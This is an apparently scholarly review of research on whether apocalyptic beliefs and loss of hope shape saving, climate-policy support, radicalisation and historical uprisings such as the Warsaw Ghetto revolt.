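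In a 1993 study of survey data from individual Americans as the Cold War ended, Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod found that people whose fear of nuclear war had diminished tended to save more. This is interesting because saving involves people's own money, although a more cheerful view of life in general could have both reduced their fear and led them to save more.

The result concerns the likelihood of war, not its inevitability. The worker in the example never thinks war is certain, and saving less would be sensible at any level of risk. Saving less also doesn't mean doing less to prevent war, since a person who doubts they will live to spend a pension could give the money to a disarmament campaign. When people who expect catastrophe stop planning for old age, we therefore learn little about whether they will work to prevent the catastrophe, even if their choice may look like despair.

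### The Second Coming and the climate

Many Christians believe in the Second Coming, the return of Jesus to Earth at the end of the present age. In 2013 the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce argued that this belief makes people less willing to pay for climate policy, because the costs come now and most of the benefits come later, when believers think the world may no longer exist. In a US survey, they found that people who believed in the Second Coming were less likely to support government action on climate change, even after allowing for politics and other differences.

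Their argument applies the savings argument to a whole society. One weakness is that the Christian creeds give no date for the Second Coming, and a believer who expects it in 5,000 years has as much reason to care about the year 2100 as an atheist does. Belief in the Second Coming is also strongest in conservative churches, whose members may oppose climate policy because of what their friends, pastors and favourite broadcasters think. Statistical adjustments seldom remove all of that influence.

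Pew Research Center's *About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe humanity is ‘living in the end times’* reports a survey that asked about the end times to see whether this belief affected views on the environment. The answers give some information about timing, but a person who says that these are the end times may expect the end next year or in several centuries, and may or may not think that anyone can influence it.

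Believers also disagree about what the end will be like. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* reviews the literature on end-times belief and climate attitudes and finds the evidence mixed. It describes a study of young evangelicals, mostly undergraduates, who saw the apocalypse more as a chance for renewal than as destruction. They could reasonably see damage to the Earth either as part of God's plan or as an offence against it.

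Religion might also make the end of humanity easier to accept. In *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues found in two studies that people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity than people who didn't. This somewhat resembles the experiments on denial, except that here a comforting belief seems to have made the bad news easier to take. In three further studies, however, people who believed in a soul became more resistant to scientific evidence of humanity's end after thinking about "symbolic" immortality, which usually means living on through one's children, work or nation. People who accept such a prediction haven't necessarily given up, and facing it calmly might make them better at doing something about it.

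### Five kinds of apocalypse

A newer study, *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes several of the beliefs that earlier research had combined. It starts from the idea that such beliefs might lead people towards anything from passive comfort to revolutionary violence. The researchers developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then used it to survey 1,409 Americans. They registered the survey's design and analysis in advance. The survey sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

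The questionnaire has five scales, and two people who both expect the world to end soon can differ on the other four. After completing it, each participant read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (which included AI). Participants then rated how severe the risk was, how much they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it.

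The results below come mainly from Petrova (2026), *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, and from a UC Irvine release, *Apocalypse now*.

| Scale | What it measures | What a high score went with |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Seeing risks as more severe, and more support for extreme action |
| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | Seeing risks as more severe |
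| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Less support for extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence a person has over it | More support for extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Whether it will turn out to be good or bad | More tolerance of risk, and more support for extreme action |

Accounts of the study differ on whether people who blamed humans were also more likely to support extreme action. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In Their Lifetime*, reports that they were. UBC Psychology mentions the effect for people who thought the end was both near and caused by humans, while Petrova links blaming humans only with seeing risks as severe.

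The contrast between human and divine causes fits the expected-value argument. If people are causing the end, they could presumably stop, so government action could make catastrophe less likely, and there is more reason to hurry if the end is close. If God has fixed the end, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the same, and acting would achieve nothing. In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that people who see the end as the fulfilment of a supernatural prophecy are unwilling to take costly action against risks like climate change.

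This also suggests that believers in Barker and Bearce's survey may have opposed climate policy because they thought God was in charge. Barker and Bearce argued that believers opposed it because they expected a short future, but Billet and colleagues found that people who thought the end was near wanted more action. The two beliefs often occur together, since evangelicals scored high on both, and a survey that asks only about the Second Coming can't separate their effects.

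But an end can be near without being inevitable. The finding about nearness is good evidence that gloom doesn't make everyone passive, but it provides little evidence about people who think nothing will help.

The scale for personal control comes closer to that question. According to UC Irvine, people who felt some control over the apocalypse were more willing to accept dramatic interventions in government and the economy. Psychological models of efficacy predict this result, but it is slightly odd, because how well martial law works doesn't depend on the respondent's own influence. Perhaps people who feel influential also think that society as a whole can do something. A low score is equally hard to interpret, because it could come from a fatalist or from someone who thinks that presidents can prevent a nuclear war but ordinary people like themselves can't.

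"Control" over the end of the world might also mean helping to bring it about, or making sure one is saved when it comes. DW quotes Billet as saying that people who think they have a part to play in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards can tolerate threats that distress others. For them, control seems to be as much a source of comfort as a reason to prevent catastrophe.

### What counts as extreme action

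The measure of support for extreme action is also flawed, because it averages three very different actions. Felton quotes them from the paper: spending 10% of US GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order". The first would cost roughly three times as much as the US defence budget, but Congress could vote for it, while the last would be a revolution. The average can't show whether people who expect the end want a bigger budget or a new regime, which matters a great deal for whether such beliefs encourage radical protest.

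It may also explain a result that puzzled the researchers. People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, yet they also supported more extreme action to deal with it. This remained true after the researchers allowed for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. Someone who hopes that a better world will follow this one might like the idea of overthrowing the social order whether or not it prevents a pandemic. Looking at the three actions separately would test this explanation. If it is right, people who welcome the end should be keen on overthrowing the government but not especially keen on spending a tenth of GDP.

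A more mundane possible explanation is that some people agree with most statements on a questionnaire. They would say that the end will be good, that they can tolerate the risk, and that the government should take drastic action. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that Muslim participants scored highest on average across all five scales, including both human and divine causes. Those two beliefs are compatible, since God could work through human folly, but high scores on every scale may also reflect a tendency to agree with whatever is asked. That tendency can't fully explain the results, because belief in a divine cause was associated with less support for extreme action.

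### Why the survey can't show causes

All of these results come from asking the same people several questions at one time. Registering the analysis in advance makes it less likely that the researchers picked out flattering results, but it doesn't show which belief came first. Someone who is terrified of nuclear war may conclude that the world will end soon, which seems at least as likely as apocalyptic belief shaping their view of the risk. The belief that global risks are severe is also so similar to the belief that the end is near that it would be surprising if the two did not go together.

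Support for extreme action is less similar, so its link with nearness is more informative. The link could still have another cause, since a person who has lost all trust in politicians may both expect collapse and want the government gone. Petrova notes that the researchers adjusted for neuroticism and political conservatism, but neither measures distrust.

StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% of the differences in how much risk they could tolerate. These are respectable figures for survey research. The article wrongly compares them with a figure of less than 6% for political conservatism, which measures how well conservatism predicts end-of-world beliefs, not attitudes to risk.

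The age pattern is ambiguous too. In most groups, younger people held stronger end-of-world beliefs than older people, but among evangelicals and Muslims the beliefs were as strong or stronger in older people. These beliefs may weaken in most groups as people get older and see that the world hasn't ended. Or today's young people may be more pessimistic than earlier generations and remain so. Only a survey that followed the same people for many years could separate these explanations.

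UBC Psychology quotes Billet as saying that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. His survey gives little support to this, since people who thought the end was near wanted more government action. But the survey didn't measure personal effort, so dread could still undermine that.

It is also unclear how seriously people mean what they tell pollsters about the end of the world. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012, when many people were talking about a Mayan prophecy for that December. One person in seven said the end was near, but few of them seem to have acted on this by, for example, taking out large loans they never expected to repay. The article suggests that some people may enjoy predictions of climate breakdown in the same way, though it does not suggest this of the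 climate scientists who make them.

This is only an impression, and banks are reluctant to lend to people who say they won't repay. Saving would be a better test than borrowing. In the 2026 survey of 1,409 Americans, 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. If they meant it, they should be putting less into their pensions than people of the same age and income who disagreed.

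## Does losing hope in ordinary politics breed support for radical action?

Losing hope in ordinary politics seems to make some people more supportive of violence, but the effect is usually small and depends on what else they think might work. Hardly any of the research concerns climate change or AI. Psychologists have mostly asked students about tuition fees, and Muslims about discrimination and war.

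The answer also depends on what "radical" means. Some people use the word for disruptive but peaceful protest, such as blocking a road, and others for sabotage and violence. It can also mean wanting to replace the political or economic system, or wanting a strong leader to rule by emergency powers. A person can support one of these and oppose the rest. Someone who blocks a motorway may only want a home insulation programme, and someone who wants to abolish capitalism may do nothing more than vote for a small party. An anarchist saboteur would oppose emergency rule because it makes the existing state more powerful.

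### Why people join protests

On the standard account, people are more likely to protest if they identify with a group, are angry because they think others treat it unjustly, and believe that it can succeed by acting together (collective efficacy). In *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined 182 estimates of these effects and found that each was medium-sized. Identity also works partly through anger and collective efficacy, as *When social movements fail or succeed* explains. People who feel part of a group tend to see more injustice against it and have more confidence in its strength.

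Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) repeated this analysis with 1,235 estimates from 123,707 people and added moral conviction, the sense that a cause is a matter of right and wrong. Their supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, reports a correlation of 0.40 between efficacy and collective action when researchers measured something other than behaviour, such as intentions. Efficacy therefore accounts for about 16% of the variation in how willing people say they are to act. That is a lot for a single belief, but many people could still protest without much hope.

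On this account, people who think their group can't win should mostly stay at home. But Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour* that nearly all the evidence came from lawful protest. They suspected that such people might be more likely to turn to violence.

### Nothing to lose

According to the "nothing to lose" hypothesis, people who think lawful action is useless turn to non-normative action. If a group's position won't improve by accepted means, the group risks little by breaking the rules and might unsettle a situation that would otherwise stay the same. This fits prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, in which people faced with a certain loss tend to prefer a gamble that might avoid it. In 2004, the researcher Masters found support for the hypothesis in interviews with militants from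 Northern Ireland and Palestine.

Some older studies found similar results. After the 1965 Watts riots in Los Angeles, Ransford found that people who felt powerless were more willing to use violence. In a 1990 experiment by Wright, Taylor and Moghaddam, members of a disadvantaged group chose action that broke social norms when the experimenters made it impossible to join the advantaged group.

The phrase comes from four experiments by Scheepers, Spears and colleagues (2006), in *Diversity in in-group bias*. They varied whether a group had high or low status, whether its status could change, and whether it was communicating with its own members or with the other group. Low-status groups with no prospect of change favoured themselves in more extreme ways than the other groups did, apparently to try to improve their position. These groups had little hope of any change, which is broader than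 a lack of confidence in lawful methods.

This is very different from political action, because the participants expressed their hostility through the rewards and ratings they gave to the other group. Accounts of the result also differ, even though Russell Spears worked on both papers. Scheepers and colleagues reported that these groups behaved this way whoever the audience was, while Tausch and colleagues describe the hostility as aimed particularly at an audience from the other group.

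### Three surveys of protesters and Muslims

Tausch and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real political disputes. In January 2008, they surveyed students in Hesse, Germany, where the state had introduced tuition fees. The students rated statements such as "I think students have already lost the fight against tuition fees", then said how likely they were to take part in various protests. In India, the researchers asked Muslim students whether Muslims could overcome their difficulties together and how far the students supported some Muslim groups' use of violence. In Britain, they recruited Muslims through a Facebook advertisement and asked about British foreign policy in Muslim countries.

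The British questions about efficacy were quite different from the others. They asked whether voting decides how the country is run, whether respondents felt well represented, and whether they could rely on the government to do the right thing.

Each number in the table is the change in an outcome associated with a one-point rise in efficacy. The outcomes use different scales, so the sizes of these changes can't be compared between rows.

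| Sample | What low efficacy meant | Lawful action | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 332 German students | Students can't win, with no method specified | Less willing (0.36) | Slightly more willing (−0.02) |
| 157 Muslim students in India | Muslims can't improve their situation, with no method specified | Not measured | No clear link (−0.16, p = 0.20) |
| 466 British Muslims | Voting and the government don't work for people like me | Less willing to protest (0.16) or vote (0.25) | More favourable to attacks on military forces (−0.06), no clear link for attacks on civilians (−0.01) |

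The German result for violence is statistically significant but very small. If it is on the original seven-point scale, a student with no faith in the movement would score about a tenth of a point higher than one with complete faith. Almost everyone said they were very unlikely to set fire to a building or attack the police, so a few students' answers could have produced the link.

The German students also answered questions about blocking motorways and university buildings and disrupting events. Students who thought they could win were, if anything, more willing to do these things (0.12, p = 0.08). Tausch and colleagues suggest that this is because many students regarded blockades as fairly normal by then. Losing hope did not make students keener on disruptive but peaceful protest, the kind of radical action most climate activists are likely to consider.

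The Indian survey is weak evidence either way. It had few participants, the two efficacy questions agreed only moderately with each other, and the questions about violence were rather strange. One was whether people supported some groups' decisions to use violence "even though I do not condone the violence itself".

The British survey matches the hypothesis best because it asked about faith in the political system. People at the bottom of its efficacy scale tended to view attacks on Western forces more favourably than people at the top, by about a third of a standard deviation on a typical question. But many people judge attacks on soldiers in a foreign war differently from violence at home, and the survey found no clear link between low faith in the system and support for attacks on civilians. Low faith was also linked to lawful protest in two opposing ways. People with little faith saw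 less point in protesting, but they were angrier about foreign policy, and angrier people were more willing to protest.

Contempt predicted support for violence more consistently than low efficacy did. In all three surveys, anger mainly predicted lawful protest, while people who felt contempt were more favourable to violence, whether the contempt was for supporters of fees, over Muslim disadvantage or over British foreign policy. Tausch and colleagues explain that angry people still want to correct the other side's behaviour, whereas contemptuous people no longer want a relationship with that side. They suggest that contempt develops when people protest repeatedly and nothing changes.

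If so, despair could lead to violence by making people feel contempt. This is plausible for a climate movement that has failed for decades to reduce emissions. But the British survey tested part of this explanation and found no clear link between low political efficacy and contempt (−0.12, p = 0.10).

People answered each survey only once, so the results can't show that they lost hope before they began to support radical action. Tausch and colleagues acknowledge that people who already favour violence may justify it by calling their group powerless.

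### Hopeless about what?

The German and British questions measure different kinds of despair, and the difference matters for beliefs about catastrophe. Here $p_0$ is still the probability of catastrophe without a serious effort, but $p_1$ is split into $p_L$, the probability after a serious lawful effort, and $p_R$, the probability after radical action. A person who believes in conditional inevitability might put $p_0$ and $p_L$ at 100% but $p_R$ at 60%, and so has a reason to turn radical. A person who believes that catastrophe is inevitable puts all three at 100%, and so has no more reason to take radical action than lawful action.

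Losing hope in lawful means could radicalise people, while losing hope in all means should make them withdraw. A question about whether "students can stop the introduction of tuition fees" can't distinguish these two attitudes, because respondents may be thinking only of lawful means or of any means.

Saab, Spears and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting aggressive collective action*, asked about the two kinds of method separately. They surveyed students online in December 2010, days before the British parliament voted on higher tuition fees and some weeks after protesters had broken into the Conservative Party's headquarters. They excluded people who thought the fees were fair, which left 243 respondents. The students rated how well petitions, demonstrations and walkouts would work to prevent a vote for higher fees. They also rated how well it would work to break into party offices, attack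 offices, and throw eggs or rotten fruit at politicians. They then said how strongly they supported or opposed these aggressive actions.

For a second study, Saab and colleagues analysed a face-to-face poll of 533 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, conducted in August 2002 during the Second Intifada uprising. The pollsters asked whether violence against Israeli civilians made Israeli compromises more likely, whether mass non-violent action put pressure on Israel, and whether suicide bombings of civilians were a good idea.

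The table below shows estimates of average support for aggression, calculated from the published means and coefficients. "Works" means that a person's rating of the action is one standard deviation above average, and "doesn't work" means that it is one standard deviation below.

| What the person thinks | British students' support for aggressive protest (−5 to 5) | Palestinians' support for suicide bombings (0 to 10) |
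|---|---|---|
| Only peaceful action works | −3.9 | 6.8 |
| Neither works | −3.3 | 7.9 |
| Only aggression works | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Both work | 1.7 | 8.1 |

The students' support for aggression depended far more on whether they thought it works than on whether they had lost faith in peaceful protest. Students who thought neither would work still firmly opposed aggression, only 0.6 points less than those who had faith in peaceful methods. They also supported peaceful protest less, so they look more withdrawn than radical.

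In the Palestinian study, however, people who doubted both methods supported bombings about a point more than those who believed only in peaceful action, and almost as much as those who thought violence worked. So losing faith in both methods doesn't always lead people to stop supporting violence. In both studies, doubts about peaceful action mattered only among people who also doubted aggression. Those who thought aggression worked tended to support it either way.

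Saab and colleagues suggest that people may support violence they don't expect to achieve its immediate aim because they think it will attract attention or provoke an overreaction that wins sympathy later. A student can be sure that breaking windows won't change next week's vote but think it will build a movement. Others may want to preserve their honour or punish an enemy. A desire for revenge was the strongest predictor of support for bombings. The researchers adjusted for it but measured it with a single question, which probably missed some of it.

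This limits what we can learn about doomism from the studies. The people in the "neither works" row doubted that certain methods would achieve a particular goal soon, but they weren't convinced that nothing could ever help. Faced with a global catastrophe, many of them might also have had no enemy to punish.

The large effect among the students may be misleading too. The correlation between thinking that aggression works and supporting it was 0.83, which is very high for two different attitudes. People who like seeing politicians hit with eggs have an obvious motive to say that it's effective, and Saab and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out.

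### Evidence that doesn't fit

Other studies have conflicting findings on whether hopelessness is what matters. Saab and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of protesters by Louis and others, in which people who thought peaceful demonstrations influenced policy-makers were less supportive of violence. They also cite a 2012 paper by Zaal and others that included an experiment, but they write in one place that faith in peaceful action lowers support for aggressive action and in another, presumably by mistake, that it raises support.

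By contrast, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues found in 2021 that people who justified radical action after a court ruling also thought their group was more effective. Research on crowds similarly finds that people feel empowered by their unity before they confront the police. In Ginges and Atran's survey of Israeli settlers, willingness to use violence if the government dismantled settlements depended on whether the settlers thought violence was righteous, not on whether they thought it worked. Saab and colleagues object that the settlers rated how well violence works in Israeli society in general, not in the situation they had been asked to imagine.

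Group identity doesn't always have the effect the standard account predicts either. In the two studies in *By Any Means Necessary?* (2015), support for radical action was strongest among people who identified only weakly with their disadvantaged group, especially when the group accepted its disadvantage as legitimate. The researchers argue that committed members worry that radical action would damage the group's image, while weakly identified members have less to lose. This might apply to a campaigner who thinks the public has accepted the risk of catastrophe. Such a campaigner has lost hope in other people more than in any particular method, and may care little what those people think of sabotage.

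### Tearing the system down

A person can also want to destroy the political system without joining any protest. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux call one version of this the "Need for Chaos". Their questionnaire asks, for example, whether people agree that society should burn to the ground, or that its institutions are beyond repair and we need to tear them down and start again. In eight American studies published together in 2023, people with high scores were more willing to share hostile political rumours, whichever party they attacked.

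Petersen and colleagues think the Need for Chaos arises when people who care a lot about status feel that society has pushed them to the margins, and hope to rise in the disorder. They don't attribute it to a loss of hope, although the statement about starting again is close to conditional inevitability. People with this motive don't need to expect a catastrophe, and may instead look forward to one. Sharing a rumour is also a much smaller step than joining a revolution.

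In an earlier paper, from 2021, Arceneaux, Petersen and others analysed surveys from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. They found that some people with high scores seemed to want to rebuild society, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. A person who has concluded that only a new system can prevent catastrophe would presumably belong to the first group, but the total score measures only support for chaos and doesn't distinguish between the two.

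### Wanting a strong leader

Fear of collapse can also make people want more order. Stefanie Sprong and colleagues (2019) surveyed 6,112 people in 28 countries and found that those who saw more economic inequality were more likely to wish for a strong leader, even one willing to challenge democratic values. "Anomie", the perception that society is breaking down, partly explained the link. They found the same pattern in a survey of 515 Australians and in two experiments, with 96 and 296 people. Charlie Crimston and colleagues (2022) reported that perceived breakdown also helped explain a link between moral polarisation and support for strong leaders, both progressive and authoritarian.

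People in these studies wanted someone to repair society, so they can't have thought it was beyond repair. If they had lost hope, it was in leaders who have to win votes and share power. A person convinced that AI will kill everyone whatever anyone does has no reason to want a strong leader.

Immo Fritsche and colleagues (2012) tested whether the threat of climate change has a similar effect. In studies in Germany and Britain, they reminded some participants how global warming could harm their country. Those participants became more authoritarian in general and more hostile towards groups such as criminals. The ones who identified strongly with their nation also approved more of groups that uphold the system, such as judges.

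Approving of judges is the opposite of turning against existing institutions. The reminders also described how much harm warming could do without saying it was too late to prevent it, so the studies concern fear rather than the belief that catastrophe is inevitable. A follow-up by Markus Barth, Fritsche and others (2018) found that the threat made people conform more to their group's norms. That supports the idea that people unite under threat, but it doesn't directly replicate the effect on authoritarian attitudes, since a group's norms may be democratic or green.

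Research on other threats suggests that the type of danger matters. *Conflict Changes How People View God* (Caluori, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,065 people in which drawing attention to conflict raised support for a tightly regulated society, and with it the importance people gave to a punitive God. It also cites work in which reminders of terrorist attacks increased support for surveillance and authoritarian leaders.

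But in one of its surveys, of 372 American believers, worry about climate change went together with worries about poverty and pollution, not with worries about foreign attack. Belief in a punitive God was linked to fear of attack and conflict (0.41) but not to this broader group of worries (0.01). The survey didn't measure authoritarian politics, so this is only a hint that people may want harsh rule when they fear an enemy, and not simply whenever they fear a disaster. Fear of AI might therefore increase support for harsh rule if people picture a hostile foreign power using it, but not if they picture a laboratory accident.

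### Radical climate action

Little research has examined whether people who think it's too late for the climate are more radical. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* examines who supports radical tactics. Its title names youth, personality and the sense of belonging to a victimised group, none of which is the same as hopelessness. A young person may feel wronged by older generations and still think there is time to put it right, which would give them a stronger reason to act than someone who thinks it's too late has.

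The polls described earlier and the registered trial by Bilén and colleagues can't settle the question either, because they don't separate despair about lawful politics from despair in general.

A better survey would ask people for $p_0$, $p_L$ and $p_R$ separately, and then whether they approve of blockades, sabotage, a new political system and emergency rule. If the reasoning above is right, people who see a large gap between $p_L$ and $p_R$ should be the most radical, however high they put the overall chance of catastrophe. If people who put all three at 100% were just as radical, that would suggest they want to express anger or take revenge more than to prevent catastrophe. However, people who already like sabotage might adjust their probability estimates to justify it.

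### From approval to action

Tausch and Saab, with their colleagues, measured intentions and approval, and it's hard to know how well either predicts behaviour. In Agostini and van Zomeren's supplement, identity, injustice and efficacy predicted behaviour less well than they predicted other measures, such as stated intentions, though the links with behaviour were still sizeable. Moral conviction predicted both equally well (0.36), but only ten of the estimates for moral conviction involved behaviour. Much of this research concerns lawful protest, which is easy to join. The gap between intentions and behaviour is probably wider for sabotage, which requires skill, accomplices and a willingness to go to prison.

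Many of the British students were probably just expressing anger when they rated how likely they were to take part in the aggressive actions. Their average rating was 2.69 on a scale from 0 to 9, which seems remarkably high for a group recruited through a shopping rewards website. They also gave nearly the same answer for throwing an egg as for attacking a party office (the scale's published reliability implies an average correlation of about 0.94 between its three items). People who were really planning something would surely distinguish between the two.

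Surveys can also understate the willingness to act, since people may not admit to planning a crime. But even where approval of violence is common, very few people commit it. Palestinians' average support for suicide bombings in the 2002 poll was 7.7 out of 10, but there were somewhat over a hundred such attacks during the whole uprising. The West Bank and Gaza had more than a million adults, so if even half approved, there were thousands of supporters for every bomber.

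Approval still matters, because sympathisers can give violent groups money, shelter and recruits, but it doesn't show what the sympathisers themselves will do. If a poll finds that despairing people approve of sabotage a little more than others do, we still can't tell whether any of them will attempt it. An ordinary sample of a thousand people would probably not include anyone who did.

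## What have movements done when disaster seemed certain?

Sociologists usually explain protest by hope. In his 1982 book on the American civil rights movement, Doug McAdam argued that political opportunities and strong organisations lead to revolt only if people also undergo a change of mind, which he called "cognitive liberation". They stop seeing the authorities as legitimate, stop treating their situation as fate, and come to believe that they can change it together. In his account, Black Americans had good grounds for this confidence, because Black voters in northern cities had gained political influence, and churches and colleges gave southern campaigners places to organise.

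In 1988 David Snow and Robert Benford wrote that an organiser has to explain what is wrong, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to join in. Benford later studied the reasons that American campaigners against nuclear weapons gave. They told people that the danger was severe, that it was urgent, that action could work, and that taking part was the right thing to do. These reasons can conflict, because a vivid account of nuclear war may convince listeners that the danger is severe but also that nobody can stop it. Someone who no longer believes that action can work can then be persuaded only by the argument that taking part is right.

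### Fighting without hope of survival

A sense of duty was enough to make some Jews in the Warsaw Ghetto fight. Between July and September 1942, German forces deported about 265,000 people from the ghetto to the Treblinka killing centre. When troops came for the rest in April 1943, several hundred poorly armed fighters held out for about four weeks. Einwohner (2003), in *Opportunity, honor, and action in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943*, argues that they acted because they lacked opportunity, since their hopeless situation led them to see resistance as a matter of honour. Theories like McAdam's would predict the opposite. Ozacky Stern (2024), in a review of Einwohner's later book *Hope and Honor*, explains that the fighters were sure they would die and preferred to die in battle.

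Hope seems to have held people back elsewhere. In *Optimism and Revolt of the Oppressed* (1997), Tiedens compared Warsaw with the Łódź Ghetto, where residents stayed optimistic about surviving and did not revolt. Vilna is a better comparison, because people there heard the same appeal to honour. At the start of 1942, more than a year before the Warsaw uprising, the poet Abba Kovner called on Vilna's Jews to fight. But Ozacky Stern recounts that most of them opposed armed resistance because the head of the Jewish council had persuaded them that the Germans would spare those who worked. Many members of the underground eventually escaped to the forests and joined the partisans.

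Thomas Maher extended the argument to death camps in 2010 by comparing Sobibór, Treblinka and Auschwitz. At Auschwitz, prisoners whom the SS forced to work in the crematoria revolted in October 1944, after learning that the SS meant to kill many of them. The wider camp underground, whose members had a better chance of living until the Soviet army arrived, held back. *Threat Assessment and Collective-Action Emergence* (Einwohner and Maher, 2011) compared two places where Jews revolted with two where they did not, and found mass resistance only where people had correctly judged the threat. *We Knew Our Time Had Come* (2014) used interviews with survivors of three smaller ghettos and reached a similar conclusion about one of them.

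| Place | What people expected | What they did together |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Death for everyone | Armed uprising |
| Łódź | Many hoped to survive | No armed uprising |
| Vilna | Most hoped to survive by working | Planned an uprising, but many fighters left for the forests |
| Sobibór | Death for everyone | Revolt and mass escape |
| Bełżec | Misjudged the threat | No revolt |
| Lachwa | Clear and immediate danger | Armed uprising |
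| Piotrków and Tarnów | Danger seemed less immediate | No collective uprising |

The revolts in the camps don't fit the argument about honour as well as Warsaw does, because the prisoners had some chance of escaping. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Jewish Uprisings in Camps*, about 1,000 prisoners took part in the Treblinka revolt in August 1943. About 200 got out, and the Germans caught and killed roughly half of them. A prisoner who joined therefore had about a one in ten chance of getting away, while one who waited for the SS to close the camp had almost none. At Sobibór about 300 escaped. These prisoners took a risk that improved their chance of survival, so they aren't an example of people who act while believing that nothing will help.

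Sobibór also shows that prisoners needed information to judge the threat. In the summer of 1943 the SS brought the last prisoners from Bełżec to Sobibór and shot them, after telling them they would work elsewhere. Prisoners at Sobibór found notes in the victims' clothes warning them what would happen when their own camp closed. But knowledge was not enough. The prisoners revolted only in October, a few weeks after a group of Jewish prisoners of war from the Soviet army arrived. One of the newcomers, Alexander Pechersky, led the revolt.

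Even in Warsaw, many people had not given up hope. In January 1943 the Germans broke off a deportation a few days after fighters had attacked them. Many residents concluded that resistance worked, and they dug bunkers in which they hoped to survive the next deportation. The people who hid during the uprising far outnumbered the fighters, who expected to die and were mostly young people without families to care for.

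### What these cases prove

The Warsaw ghetto uprising shows that people sometimes act together without hope of success, but not that hopelessness usually makes them act. Jews rose up in only about 30 of the roughly 1,000 ghettos in Poland (within its 1939 borders) and the occupied Soviet Union. Many people in the other ghettos did not know what was coming, so this isn't a fair test of how hopelessness affects action. But 23 of the uprisings took place in eastern Poland, which had less than a third of the ghettos, and Jews elsewhere were in no less danger. Something besides the threat must have mattered, such as nearby forests or the experience of underground work that some activists had gained under Soviet occupation.

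*We Knew Our Time Had Come* describes how people under such extreme oppression normally try to protect their family and closest friends. They rebel together only if that seems the best way to protect them, as it did in Lachwa. In Piotrków and Tarnów, people thought they had a better chance on their own. *Jewish resistance during the Holocaust* matched 170 survivors who had chosen either collective resistance or individual strategies such as hiding, and found that social ties and circumstances influenced the choice.

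Survivor testimony is imperfect evidence on this question. Einwohner watched about 120 video testimonies for her book, and the people who lived to give them may have had more hope, luck or help than those who died. Survivors could also have learned to talk about honour from decades of commemoration. Kovner's appeal makes it unlikely that the idea of honour came only from hindsight, but it's hard to tell how many ordinary fighters thought this way at the time.

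The Warsaw fighters also weren't fully fatalists. They thought they would die whether or not they fought, so $p_0$ and $p_1$ were the same for survival. But by fighting they could still choose how they died and influence how other people would remember them, and they valued both. A person who expects human extinction has less to gain in this way, because nobody would be left to remember them.

Einwohner and Maher identify five dimensions of threat: severity, temporality (when it will come), applicability (whether it will affect the people concerned), malleability (whether they can change it) and credibility. These help explain why such cases are a poor guide to climate change. By April 1943, people in the Warsaw ghetto knew that every Jew there faced death within days or weeks. Climate damage arrives over decades, hits some people much harder than others, and depends on how much more carbon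 people emit. A ghetto fighter who chose to fight probably gave up a few weeks of life, while a climate activist who chooses sabotage may give up years of freedom and can't be nearly as sure of being right.

### Activists who think it is too late

Before the 2009 United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, campaigners described it as the last chance to limit warming, and record numbers of people demonstrated. *Postapocalyptic narratives in climate activism* (de Moor, 2021) recounts that the summit's failure badly demobilised the movement, which recovered only in the run-up to the 2015 Paris summit. Organisers then presented Paris as a stepping stone rather than a last chance. This is some of the best evidence that telling people they have one last chance can harm a movement once that chance has passed. But it is only one case, and activists might have been just as discouraged by Copenhagen's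 failure if they had thought of it as an ordinary summit.

In 2018 the Swedish sociologists Carl Cassegård and Håkan Thörn described a "postapocalyptic" environmentalism. Its supporters believe that catastrophe has already happened, is happening now, or can no longer be prevented, whereas traditional environmentalists warn of a disaster that people can still prevent. The definition covers very different beliefs. Someone whose island is already losing land to the sea can think that catastrophe has begun and still have good reason to stop it getting worse. Thaler (2023), in *Eco-Miserabilism and Radical Hope*, uses the narrower term "eco-miserabilism" for the view that it is too late to prevent the collapse of civilisation, and writes that this view is becoming more common among environmentalists.

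De Moor studied how such views affect campaigning. Between 2017 and 2020 he did 46 interviews in Antwerp, Bristol, Hamburg, Malmö and Manchester, and he spent five weeks observing a Bristol group that he calls Carbon Free. About ten of the interviews were with officials, politicians or academic specialists, and most of the rest were with activists. He looked for groups that worked on adapting to climate change as well as preventing it, because he thought they were the most likely to have changed their strategy.

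Most of the activists seriously doubted that the world would avoid dangerous warming, but almost all their groups kept trying to cut emissions. One member of Carbon Free thought the region needed to reach zero carbon by 2030 and could do so, but believed that it wouldn't. This member was pessimistic but didn't think failure was inevitable. In the American survey of December 2013, people with the same attitude were slightly more willing to act. Other activists moved between pessimism and a belief that catastrophe was inevitable. An activist in Malmö thought on some days that it was too late, but was convinced that people could always try to do something.

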